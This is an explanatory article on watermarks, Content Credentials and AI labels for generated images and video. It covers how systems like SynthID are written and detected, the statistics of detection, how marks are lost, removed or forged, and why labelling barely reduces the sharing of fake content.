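# Why watermarking AI-generated images and video does not stop fake content spreading on social platforms

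## What watermarks, metadata and AI labels are, and how they are meant to work

Watermarking AI-generated images and video means placing a signal in them when a tool generates them, so that software can later recognise where they came from. Companies that build image generators took it up in earnest in 2023, and governments have since begun to require it. Supporters want social platforms to check uploads for the signal and tell viewers when AI made an image or video. Many also hope that fewer people will then believe or share fakes.

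Fake content is any post that misleads people about what happened or who did it, however it was made. One kind is a deepfake, which is realistic AI-generated or altered media that falsely appears authentic. Another is a genuine photograph of an old flood captioned with today's date.

### The signs one picture can carry

Suppose someone asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for a photorealistic picture of a road bridge collapsed into a river, and posts it with the name of a real town and the words "This morning", although the bridge is still standing. Several signs, which work quite differently, could reveal where the picture came from. The MIT policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) observes that the press often calls all of them "digital watermarking".

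The simplest mark is a visible logo on the picture, which anyone can see without software but can also crop out. Google made the logo optional in Gemini in August 2026, after users put its removal among their ten most popular requests, Android Authority reported. Countries that require visible marks are an exception, according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*. Suppose the person with the bridge picture switches the logo off.

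An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels of an image or the frames of a video, which software can detect but people cannot see. Google's version, SynthID, alters the pixels very slightly in a way that a matching detector can recognise. Because the signal is part of the image, it can survive when the image is copied into a new file. A screenshot, for example, is a new file but shows much the same pixels.

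Gemini also writes provenance metadata, which is stored beside the picture in the file and records how it was made and with what tool. The main shared format is Content Credentials, an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for cryptographically signed metadata. Each record contains statements (for instance, that a tool "created" the image), a structure that links them to the signer, and the signature (C2PA, 2025). One compulsory statement ties the record to the exact file, so any later change to the picture invalidates the record unless the editing software writes a new one.

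Metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways metadata can be stripped or broken. OpenAI therefore added the SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside the Content Credentials metadata it already used.

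Watermarks and metadata are both marks, meaning machine-readable signs of AI origin. A person scrolling through a feed can't read them, but may see an AI label, which is a platform's notice that a post was made or altered with AI. A platform can receive a mark without showing a label, and it can also label a post that has no mark, for instance because the uploader admitted using AI.

Labels can also be process-based or harm-based. A process-based label, such as "AI-generated" above the bridge picture, describes how the content was made, while a harm-based label, such as "Misleading", warns that the content may deceive. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested the two as separate strategies in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. The fake bridge picture could qualify for either label, but the old flood photograph with the false date could qualify only for the harm-based one.

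### What a mark can establish

Checking for a mark is a narrower task than recognising AI content in general. According to an explainer from IPTC, the news industry's standards body, software that reads Content Credentials extracts what the creator or publisher put there and confirms that nobody has tampered with it since, but does not check whether the content is AI-generated. C2PA states that a valid credential does not show that the recorded information is true. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), the Google DeepMind engineers behind SynthID, also distinguish establishing provenance from detecting AI-generated content, and regard general AI detectors as less reliable.

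A watermark detector provides almost no useful information unless it finds a mark. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds none, since someone may have removed the mark. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026, and it covers the output of four companies. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) points out that a clean scan there cannot prove that a human made the file either.

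A detector or platform can fail to recognise an AI-generated item (a false negative) or report an unmarked or human-made item as marked or AI-generated (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. With billions of uploads to scan, even a very low false positive rate means many wrongly labelled photographs.

### The promises of 2023

The policy dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, so that users know when content is AI-generated. The administration wrote in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that this "reduces the dangers of fraud and deception". DW's *AI* (2023), a news report from the same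 day, presented the measure as a way to tackle fake images. Eight more companies made commitments in September.

The pledge was narrower than the coverage suggested. Its full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), committed companies to add provenance data, a watermark or both to audio and visual content, and to offer tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given item. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which for images meant more powerful than OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It excluded content that people can easily tell from reality. It also did not commit social platforms to check for watermarks or provenance data, or to show labels, although Google and Meta both run platforms.

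Google released a beta version of SynthID on 29 August 2023 to a limited number of cloud customers using its Imagen model. In the announcement, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) gave two reasons for identifying AI content: letting people know when they are looking at generated media, and "helping prevent the spread of misinformation".

Engineers acknowledged the limits of watermarking from the start. Gowal and Kohli said SynthID was not foolproof against extreme manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page described it as no "silver bullet" for misinformation. In Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, compared watermarking to locking a front door: a burglar can still break the door down, but the lock adds a layer of protection. A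 bolder version of the idea was more popular among policymakers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*, written during the 2024 election year, Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta said it appealed as "a quick fix" in which AI tools would mark their output and social media companies would label it in the feed.

Marking has since grown enormously. Gowal and colleagues put the total at over ten billion images and video frames in October 2025. A year later, Google reported more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The two totals may not count the same things, but they show that the industry has tried the first step, which is to mark the content.

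### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Gowal and Kohli's sentence joined two aims that need separate tests. The modest aim is to tell people how content was made. The larger one is to stop misinformation. Wittenberg and colleagues built their 2023 brief around this distinction and illustrated it with examples much like these:

| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of an event that never happened; a face swapped by an algorithm | Real footage cut to remove its context; a real photograph with a false caption |
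| **Not misleading** | Digital art from a text prompt; a family photograph with strangers removed by AI | A drawing made by hand on a touchscreen; a photograph with its brightness adjusted |

A mark can help a platform identify AI-generated posts, but stopping misinformation requires identifying misleading posts, however they were made. A mark can therefore help with misinformation only when a post is both AI-generated and misleading.

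Wittenberg and colleagues give three decent reasons to tell viewers where a picture came from for its own sake. Openness about origins may have value in itself, a platform can establish how someone made a picture more easily than whether its message is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about process. By this standard, marks succeed if a viewer who wants to know where a picture came from can find out, even if nobody changes what they share.

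A label's wording affects whether it tells people how content was made or warns them that it may be misleading. In surveys in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, members of the same research team asked people how well nine labelling terms fitted twenty types of content. Respondents associated "AI-generated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" with misleading content, however it was made. They also said that either sort of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. A neutral label about process depends on that doubt to work as a warning, but the same doubt could extend to real events illustrated with AI.

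### The chain from mark to sharing

Marks reduce the spread of fake content only if every step in a sequence works. For the bridge picture, Gemini must mark its output, and the mark must survive while people save, compress, crop and repost the file. The platform must then read the mark and show a label while the post is still gaining viewers. Finally, a viewer must notice the label, conclude that the bridge may not have fallen, and for that reason not share the picture.

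The toolmakers control only the first link and part of the second. Gowal and colleagues assume that others will supply the next link. They expect detectors to run on most of the content shared on the web, including social media, and therefore far more often than the software that adds the watermarks. Google's public detector bars bulk queries, so it cannot check content on that scale, but it can help someone who already has doubts about one file.

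When Wittenberg and colleagues wrote their brief in 2023, they found little direct research on labels for AI-generated media. They relied instead on a large literature showing that warnings on posts debunked by fact-checkers reduce both belief and sharing. That finding may not carry over, because those warnings are harm-based labels, while the labels that marks make possible are process-based. Lisinska doubts that it does, arguing in *Watermarking in Images Will Not Solve AI-Generated Content Abuse* that an AI label will not counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views.

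### The chain as a product

Because each link works only on what the previous one let through, the overall effect is a product:

**share of fake-content sharing prevented = a × m × k × r × e**

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| a | the AI-made share of fake content |
| m | the share of that which is marked |
| k | the share of those marks that survive |
| r | the share of surviving marks that platforms read and turn into a label in time |
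| e | the proportional fall in sharing once a post has its label |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fake posts would collect 1,000 shares if no platform labelled anything. If half of those shares go to AI-made fakes, labels could affect at most 500. That falls to 250 if half of these involve marked pictures, to 200 if 80% of the marks survive, and to 100 if platforms label half in time. If a label then cuts sharing by a fifth, the system prevents 20 of the original 1,000 shares, or 2%, even though no single figure in the example is disastrous.

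Each factor is at most 1, so the product can never exceed the smallest of them. If a label cuts sharing by a fifth, labels would prevent only a fifth of the sharing even if every fake were AI-made and marked, every mark survived, and every label appeared instantly. Raising a factor from x to 1 multiplies the result by 1/x, so the smallest factor offers the most room for improvement. In the example, an indestructible watermark (k from 0.8 to 1) would raise the number of prevented shares from 20 to 25, while a label that stopped all sharing (e from 0.2 to 1) would raise it to 100. The product can be low even when no single factor is, since five factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.33.

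The factors count shares rather than posts, so one unlabelled fake that millions of people pass on outweighs thousands of labelled ones that nobody saw. Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The factor m should be the proportion of AI-made fakes that are marked. This may be well below the proportion for all AI pictures, because a person who means to deceive can pick a tool that adds no mark. Google's figure of 180 billion therefore cannot be used to estimate m. The factor e is the fall in a post's total sharing after labelling, but experiments often measure how much less willing one person is to share. Every share puts a post in front of new people, so a small effect on each person could add up to a larger effect on total sharing.

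The formula also leaves out some effects, which work in opposite directions. Klyman and DiResta, despite their doubts, expect watermarking to add friction for ordinary users and so probably reduce the volume of manipulative content before anyone posts it. But labels may also make unlabelled posts more credible. Earlier research found that fact-checking warnings on some posts had this effect on the rest, and Wittenberg and colleagues warned that AI labels might produce a similar "implied authenticity effect". If that happens, a fake that escapes labelling at any stage could be trusted more than if no posts were labelled at all.

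## How an invisible watermark is written into a picture and read back

An invisible watermark must be too faint for people to see, yet strong enough for software to find after someone has edited the picture. Simple methods struggle to do both. EFF, an American digital rights group, gives the example of two green squares that look the same although their colour codes differ by one bit. A program could hide a pattern in such tiny differences all over the fake bridge picture, and repeating the pattern could make the watermark survive cropping. But resizing or rotating the picture would probably destroy the watermark, because both recalculate the pixels.

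Newer systems use neural networks and hide the signal in broader patterns. Some add the watermark after the picture is finished, which engineers call post-hoc marking. Others add it while the picture is being generated.

### Adding the watermark to a finished picture

SynthID works on finished pictures. Google trained two neural networks together: an encoder, which takes a picture and returns a slightly altered copy, and a decoder, which takes any picture and returns a score. A high score means that the picture probably carries the watermark. As Gowal and colleagues formulate the problem, training goes roughly like this:

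1. The encoder marks a picture, keeping the visible difference below a fixed limit.
2. Software edits both the marked and the unmarked version at random, for example by cropping, compressing or brightening them.
3. The decoder guesses which version carries the watermark.
4. Wrong guesses lead to small adjustments in both networks.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

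**ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε**

Here x is the original picture, τ is a random edit, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess, d is the difference a viewer would perceive, and ε is the limit on that difference. The encoder learns by trial and error which changes survive editing without attracting attention, so nobody designs the pattern by hand.

The encoder can also write a payload, a string of hidden bits such as a code for the company whose tool made the picture. SynthID detects the watermark and reads the payload separately, so it can recognise a damaged watermark even when some of the payload is unreadable.

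Neither network depends on a particular image generator, which was a large part of the appeal for Google. One scheme could mark the output of all its present and future models, whereas watermarks tied to individual generators might need a separate detector for each. However, marking a picture after it has been generated always alters it a little and takes extra time, which Google tries to keep below 10% of generation time. Google also has to keep detecting earlier versions of the watermark, because it can update the decoder at any time but can't recall pictures that are already online.

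Meta's *Pixel Seal* (2025) also uses an encoder and a decoder, but keeps the watermark invisible by training the encoder against another network that classifies pictures as marked or unmarked. Earlier methods penalised the encoder for the pixels it changed, which Meta's researchers considered an unreliable guide to what people notice. For video, the system pools the signal across frames.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal to write 256 bits into each of 500 generated pictures. They then compressed one copy of each picture, cropped another by 10%, and put a third through a simulated screenshot. Their checking procedure recognised the watermark in all 1,500 copies. These edits were fairly gentle, but they resemble what happens to pictures when people share them.

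### Building the watermark into the starting noise

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise, like the static on an old television, and removing it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt. The same noise, prompt and settings can produce the same picture. Software can also run the steps approximately backwards to estimate a picture's starting noise.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) hides the watermark in the random noise from which the generator makes a picture. The generator applies a Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different sizes and directions. It writes a pattern of rings into the centre of the transform, converts the result back into noise, and makes the picture as usual. To check a picture, a detector runs the model backwards to recover the noise, applies the same transform and looks for the rings. The method requires no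 extra training, and the rings hold up well against crops, flips and rotations. But a detector can tell only a few ring patterns apart, as *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) explains, so the method is better suited to showing that a picture came from a certain model than to showing which user asked for it.

Rings also make the noise less random, which can affect the pictures. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) summarises an earlier method, Gaussian Shading, that avoids this problem. It encrypts the message so that its bits look random, then chooses noise that encodes those bits while following the same statistical distribution as ordinary noise. The original version needed a new encryption key for every picture, and somebody had to keep track of them all, but the 2025 version can reuse one key.

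Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, describe a related scheme for carrying a message in noise. The generator draws its random numbers in the normal way and keeps their sizes, but makes each number positive if the corresponding bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. About half the numbers in ordinary noise are positive, so the marked noise looks no different. Some versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, start from 16,384 such numbers, enough to repeat a short message many times.

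Repeating each bit helps because the recovered noise is only an estimate. For example, the detector usually doesn't know the prompt, so it runs the model backwards with an empty one. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes each of 64 bits into 31 places and reads it back by majority vote. It also reports a test of Gaussian Shading on 100 generated pictures, in which more than 99.7% of the bits were still correct after JPEG compression, blurring or a 50% crop.

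These watermarks can be very durable, but they are awkward to read. Reading one requires running the model backwards, which only someone with access to the model can do, and the WaveMark detector takes 50 steps to do this for a single picture. That is a serious drawback for a social platform, which would have to scan every upload.

### How a detector decides

Because edits damage some of the hidden bits, a detector needs a rule for how many must match. Suppose the message has n bits and the detector knows what they should be. In an unmarked picture, each bit that the detector reads has a one in two chance of matching, like a coin toss. If X is the number of matches, the chance that an unmarked picture reaches the threshold t is

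**P(X ≥ t) = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k bits out of n. This is the false positive rate.

Cao and colleagues use 64 bits and require 46 to match, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 10,000. In a billion unmarked uploads, that would produce about 309,000 false positives. Requiring 51 matches brings the rate just below one in a million, which would still produce just under 1,000 false positives in a billion unmarked uploads.

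A stricter threshold also misses more of the pictures that do carry the watermark. Suppose that editing has left each hidden bit with an 85% chance of reading correctly, independently of the others. The last column of this table shows how often the detector would then miss the watermark:

| Matches required, out of 64 | False positives per billion unmarked uploads | Damaged watermarks missed |
|---|---|---|
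| 46 | 309,000 | 0.2% |
| 51 | 940 | 9% |
| 54 | 10 | 36% |

Longer messages make it easier to choose a matching threshold. If the detector requires three quarters of the bits to match, a 64-bit message gives a false positive rate of about 4 in 100,000. With the 256 bits that Nemecek and colleagues used, the rate falls below one in a thousand trillion.

These calculations treat the bits as independent, fair coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually aren't. If brick walls tended to push several bits in the same direction, for example, photographs of them would trigger the detector more often than the formula predicts. The researchers recommend comparing each picture's score with those of a large calibration set of unmarked pictures. If 9 out of 99,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (1 + 9)/(99,999 + 1), or 0.01%. The detector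 reports a watermark only when the p-value is low enough, and it can leave doubtful cases undecided.

This avoids the coin-toss assumption, but it takes many unmarked pictures. With n of them, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million needs about a million pictures. They also have to resemble what people upload.

### What a result says about a post

Suppose AI tools made 10% of the posts on a platform, and 60% of those carry a readable mark. Out of 1,000 posts, 60 are AI-made with a readable mark, 40 are AI-made without one, and 900 are human-made. If a check finds no mark, the probability that the post is AI-made is 40/(40 + 900), or about 4%, down from 10% before the check. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made the post.

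People tend to check pictures they already suspect, so a negative result is even less reassuring. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI made the bridge picture should lower that only to 29% after finding no mark. The 29% figure assumes that suspicious AI pictures carry marks as often as other AI pictures. If people who want to deceive choose their tools carefully and only 20% of their pictures have a readable mark, the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

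Finding a mark is much stronger evidence. A billion posts in the same proportions would include 60 million readable marks, and a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag fewer than 1,000 posts. A flag is less reliable where marks are rare. If only one post in 100,000 carried a mark, the same detector would find about 10,000 real marks and wrongly flag about 1,000 posts, so one flag in eleven would be wrong.

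### Invisibility, payload and robustness

Engineers want a watermark to be invisible, store a lot of information and survive heavy editing, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. A stronger signal is easier to detect but also easier to see. At a given strength, a longer message has less signal for each bit, so edits damage it more easily.

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with several other systems, including StegaStamp, an academic system from 2020. StegaStamp's watermarks were almost perfectly readable after added noise or loss of image quality, but it recognised only about a quarter of marked pictures after crops, rotations and similar changes. Human raters also found more visible flaws in its pictures than in those of any other system.

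Hiding a watermark from statistical analysis can also make it harder to read back. The sign-setting scheme that Lee and Chang describe is designed to make marked and unmarked noise indistinguishable to anyone without the key. In tests by Cao and colleagues, its detector read every bit correctly in unaltered pictures, but only 79% of them after JPEG compression. Gaussian Shading, which offers a weaker guarantee of indistinguishability, lost almost no accuracy.

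A watermark is easier to hide in a photograph of a collapsed bridge, which has plenty of texture, than in a logo, pencil sketch or nearly blank image. Requiring it to be invisible even in images with little texture weakens it in all pictures, so Gowal and colleagues suggest that a developer can do better overall by leaving some of those images unmarked. That seems reasonable if the aim is to catch realistic fakes, although a false chart or document might also be mostly blank and so go unmarked.

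Google relies on people to judge whether a watermark is invisible, because automatic measures of image quality sometimes missed obvious flaws. Its engineers looked at marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They generally wanted their success rate to stay between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. Outside raters then looked at single pictures and reported anything that seemed wrong, which is closer to how people see pictures in a feed. Each system in the comparison received 10,000 of these ratings, half for marked pictures.

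### How well SynthID survives editing

Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies. It stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common types of edit, including crops, rotations, filters, compression and overlaid text. In one test they varied the strength of each edit at random, and in another they set it to the most severe level they considered reasonable. The strongest competing system was Meta's Watermark Anything.

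| Edits | Marked pictures recognised by SynthID-O | By Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, most severe strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, most severe strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The payload was more fragile than the watermark. In the hardest test, which combined several severe edits, SynthID-O read 89% of the payload's bits correctly. When Gowal and colleagues used the payload alone to decide whether a picture carried the watermark, the detection rate in that test fell from 98% to about 92%. This supports Google's decision to keep detecting the watermark separate from reading the payload.

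On these figures, ordinary editing destroys very few SynthID watermarks, so this step works well. But the results come from Google's own test of the partner version, which may not perform exactly like the one in Gemini. They also predate *Pixel Seal*, which reports clear improvements over earlier systems. None of the 30 edits was a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark, which would be a much harder test.

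The false positive rate matters more for social platforms. The experiment fixed this rate at 0.1%, averaged over the severe edits, and at that rate a billion unmarked uploads would produce a million false positives. A platform would want a far stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the marked pictures. It is hard to tell from this experiment how many more, because 10,000 photographs are too few to measure a false positive rate of one in a million.

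Google is more cautious on the public help page for its detector. According to Rijo, the company acknowledges there that the detector can, very rarely, report a watermark in a file that never had one. It also warns that heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate, and advises people to upload the best copy they can find, but there may be no better copy of a picture that has passed through several group chats.

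### Who can run a detector

Developers have to decide who can use the detector. EFF points out that a public detector helps people who want to remove watermarks, because they can keep editing a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Keeping the detector secret avoids this, but then every check has to go through the company that owns it. A platform that wanted to label AI content automatically would have to send all its posts to the big AI companies.

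Google began with a restricted detector and has gradually opened it up. In 2025 it gave selected journalists, researchers and media professionals access to the detection website. Ordinary users could previously check files only in the Gemini app, but Indicator reported in May 2026 that they could now also do so in Google's search tools and in Gemini in the Chrome browser. The website opened to the public in October, with daily limits. Rijo reports that people now make about a million checks a day across Google's products. That is still very few compared with the number of posts platforms handle.

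Daily limits also slow attackers down, though perhaps not enough. Lee and Chang argue that an attacker could spread requests over many accounts. They showed that a batch of requests prepared in advance could defeat a defence designed to hide how a detector makes its decisions. They tested watermarks in starting noise, so the result does not carry over directly to SynthID, but it is a reason for caution about large-scale public access.

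Meta, by contrast, has published the code for Pixel Seal. Anyone can run the detector without asking Meta, and a platform could build it into its own systems. Gowal and colleagues warn that open models make watermarks particularly easy to remove, because attackers can study exactly how they work.

Detectors also read only the kinds of watermark they were built to recognise. OpenAI checks images, audio files and PDFs only for signs of its own tools, and its service for developers has the same restriction. The check may detect nothing even in a picture from one of the company's older models, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance* page.

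Google's detector covers more because other companies have adopted SynthID. In October 2026 it covered only Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind promised on its *Google SynthID* page that Apple would follow "soon". Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, also named the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as a partner, although the detector's front page did not list it in October.

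This shared system spares fact-checkers some work, but a person checking the bridge picture may still have to try several tools.

Platforms need a check they can run automatically. InfoQ (2026) describes a Google Cloud service that lets businesses check images for signs that they were generated by Google's models or other popular ones, and suggests labelling as one use. The service looks for unusual noise and other traces in the pixels, so it appears closer to a general AI detector than to a watermark reader, and may share such detectors' lower reliability. It accepts still images in three common formats, but not video.

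## How marks are lost, removed or forged

A detector can find a mark only if the file still carries it. Ordinary handling can destroy marks by accident, though this mostly affects metadata. People can also deliberately remove both metadata and watermarks, although watermarks take more effort to remove, and they can forge either. A file can even carry two marks that contradict each other.

### Accidental loss

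A screenshot of the bridge picture loses the Content Credentials but normally keeps the watermark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* therefore suggests checking metadata in the original file, not in a screenshot. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that switching off Gemini's visible logo also leaves the invisible watermark in place.

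Uploading a picture to a social platform can also strip its metadata, and even a record that stays with the file can become invalid. Nemecek and colleagues explain that Content Credentials include a hash, a short code that software calculates from the exact bytes of the file. Saving a JPEG again changes the bytes, so the code no longer matches, even if the picture looks the same. Requiring an exact match also allows the record to expose tampering. A watermark detector accepts an approximate match, so it tolerates damage but can't show that the rest of the picture is unaltered.

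C2PA also allows a looser link, called a soft binding, which identifies a picture by a watermark or by a fingerprint of its general appearance. This link can survive recompression, but Nemecek and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a different picture with a matching fingerprint, which would be linked to someone else's record.

How well a watermark survives accidental damage depends on its design. When it launched SynthID, Google DeepMind (2023) noted that resizing alone could destroy some earlier invisible watermarks. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary edits on eight research watermarks that carry hidden messages. On average, the detectors still read 94% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression and 90% after added noise. Compression barely affected one older method, but a change in brightness or contrast reduced its accuracy to about 50%, no better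 than chance. SynthID looks much sturdier, at least in Google's own tests.

The detectors that companies offer the public have a weaker record. Requirements for such tools took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026. Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, then looked for them at thirteen companies that make AI images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The study ran 243 tests in all, and only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own tool. When a detector fails to find a mark, the user cannot tell whether the mark was missed or was never there.

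### Why watermarks are removable in principle

Deleting metadata takes no skill, since a screenshot does it. Removing a watermark is harder, but two theorems suggest that a determined person can often do it. Both start from the fact that a picture can be changed in thousands of tiny ways and still look as good and show the same thing. An invisible watermark has to be made of changes like these, so anyone who can make more of them without spoiling the picture can weaken the watermark.

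Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, assume that the watermark changes the pixels by no more than a fixed total amount. Their attacker has only marked pictures, with no knowledge of the scheme and no access to its detector. They prove that enough random alteration makes the marked and unmarked versions so alike that no detector can reliably tell them apart, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. In the simplest case, the result amounts to

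**share of watermarks missed ≥ Φ(z − Δ/σ)**

Here Δ is the total change that the watermark makes to the picture, σ is the typical size of the random change that the attacker makes to each pixel value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of z depends on how many false positives the detector allows, and is about 3.1 for one in 1,000. At that rate, every possible detector misses at least 98% of the watermarks if Δ equals σ, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 3% if Δ is five times σ. An attacker therefore has to damage the picture more to erase a stronger watermark.

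The theorem does not cover watermarks that slightly change a picture's content, such as Tree-Ring, because these can greatly alter many pixels. Tree-Ring survived Zhao and colleagues' own tests, and they recommended more work on watermarks of this kind.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, reach a broader conclusion from different assumptions. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the picture's quality, and weak if it survives only a specified set of changes. Their attacker needs two abilities:

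- judging whether an altered picture is still as good a response to the original prompt
- making small random changes that often preserve this quality, and that can lead fairly quickly to any of the other good responses

Anyone with both abilities can almost always produce an unmarked picture at least as good as the original, without having the secret key or knowing which watermark the tool uses. Strong watermarking is therefore impossible under these assumptions.

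The proof relies on the fact that a detector with few false positives can treat only a small share of all the good pictures of, say, a collapsed bridge as marked. Someone who moves from one of these pictures to another for long enough will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one. It may show a slightly different bridge, but any convincing collapsed bridge will do. A forger who needs a particular politician's face in a particular room has fewer pictures to choose from, though probably still plenty. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy, because a model that can make good pictures should generally be able to judge them too.

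Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Cao and colleagues tested a removal method on the eight watermarks that carry messages, and it cut the share of correctly read bits to 53% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also tested it on 20 pictures carrying SynthID, and Gemini's check found the watermark in none of them afterwards.

The sample is small, although 20 successes out of 20 would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 86%. Gemini is also an imperfect detector. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from it about a doctored image that the White House had posted, and Lead Stories (2026) reported that it could confuse results within a single chat. But Gemini found the watermark in all 20 pictures after a weaker removal method, so its answers in this test were probably not random. A capable attacker can apparently remove SynthID, but the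 test is too small to show how reliably.

### A security proof against limited attackers

In October 2026, Lee and Chang published a proof that might seem to contradict these results. Their attacker can collect many marked and unmarked pictures and send the detector a large batch of queries, but must write all the queries before seeing any answers. The attacker then has to remove the watermark from a new picture while changing it by at most ε. For a new watermark that they designed, which sits in the starting noise, they prove that

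**chance of removal with a chosen change of size ε ≤ chance of removal with random noise of size √2 × ε**

apart from a negligible difference. In other words, studying the pictures and querying the detector gives the attacker little advantage over someone who simply adds about 40% more noise at random.

The guarantee is only a comparison, and enough random noise will still destroy the watermark. It is compatible with *Watermarks in the Sand*, which lets the attacker change the original greatly as long as the new picture is good. Lee and Chang limit the size of the change, measured in the starting noise. Their proof does not cover attacks that exploit errors in recovering that noise from a picture, so Lee and Chang could examine those only by experiment.

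The restriction on queries also matters, because Lee and Chang think an attacker who could adapt each query to the previous answers would probably learn the secret pattern eventually. They leave a defence against this to future work. Their largest test against an earlier defence allowed about 268 million queries, while people make roughly one million checks a day across all of Google's products, so daily limits could slow such an attack a great deal. Limits would not stop someone who had a copy of the detector. The proof also does not cover SynthID, which adds its signal to finished pictures.

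### The traces that removal leaves

Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a detector for each of six removal methods. Each detector caught at least 99% of the pictures from its method, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Of 750 pictures they checked from five of the methods, only one had lost its watermark, still resembled the original and escaped detection.

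A platform could not rely on a detector that looks for traces of watermark removal to scan every upload. If people had removed the watermark from one upload in 10,000, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be wrong about 99 out of every 100 uploads it flagged. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more removals, and compression makes the traces harder to detect. For one removal method, the detector caught 70% of compressed pictures at a 1% false positive rate, but only 41% at 0.1%.

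The software was also set up in advance to detect each removal method, and might miss an unfamiliar one. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised assumptions, someone could remove a mark without leaving a trace. For now, the traces seem most useful to an investigator who already doubts a particular picture.

### False and contradictory marks

Intact marks can also mislead. Suppose someone opens the bridge picture in an editing program, which saves it with a new signed record. The record lists an edit and names the program, but omits that AI generated the picture. The signature is still valid because its validity does not depend on whether the record is true. The pixels still contain Gemini's watermark, which indicates that AI made the picture, but someone who checked only the record could mistake it for an edited photograph.

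Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash". They produced it without breaking any cryptography, because the C2PA specification does not require signers to declare that a picture was generated by AI. Someone could exploit this gap deliberately, but an editing program could presumably cause the same clash by accident if it dropped the earlier record.

The obvious remedy is to compare the two marks. Some tools already read both kinds: according to the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, Gemini can check Content Credentials as well as SynthID, and OpenAI's detector also looks for both. Reading both is not enough, though, unless the software also checks whether they agree. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that did this. A platform could reasonably interpret the combinations as follows:

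| Signed record | AI watermark | What a platform should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | The origin is unknown |
| Missing or invalid | Found | An AI tool probably made or altered the picture, and the record may have been lost |
| Valid, declares AI | Found or not found | An AI tool made or altered the picture, according to the signer |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Not found | The signer vouches for the stated history, but AI remains possible |
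| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The marks conflict, and an AI tool probably made or altered the picture |

In the last case the watermark should usually count for more, because it is positive evidence, while the record only omits something. The platform should not present the record as proof of authenticity, but it should not call the post misleading either, since the same conflict could arise if someone used AI to remove a stranger from a real family photograph. "Made or edited with AI" would be a fair label, and a person should review the post before any penalty.

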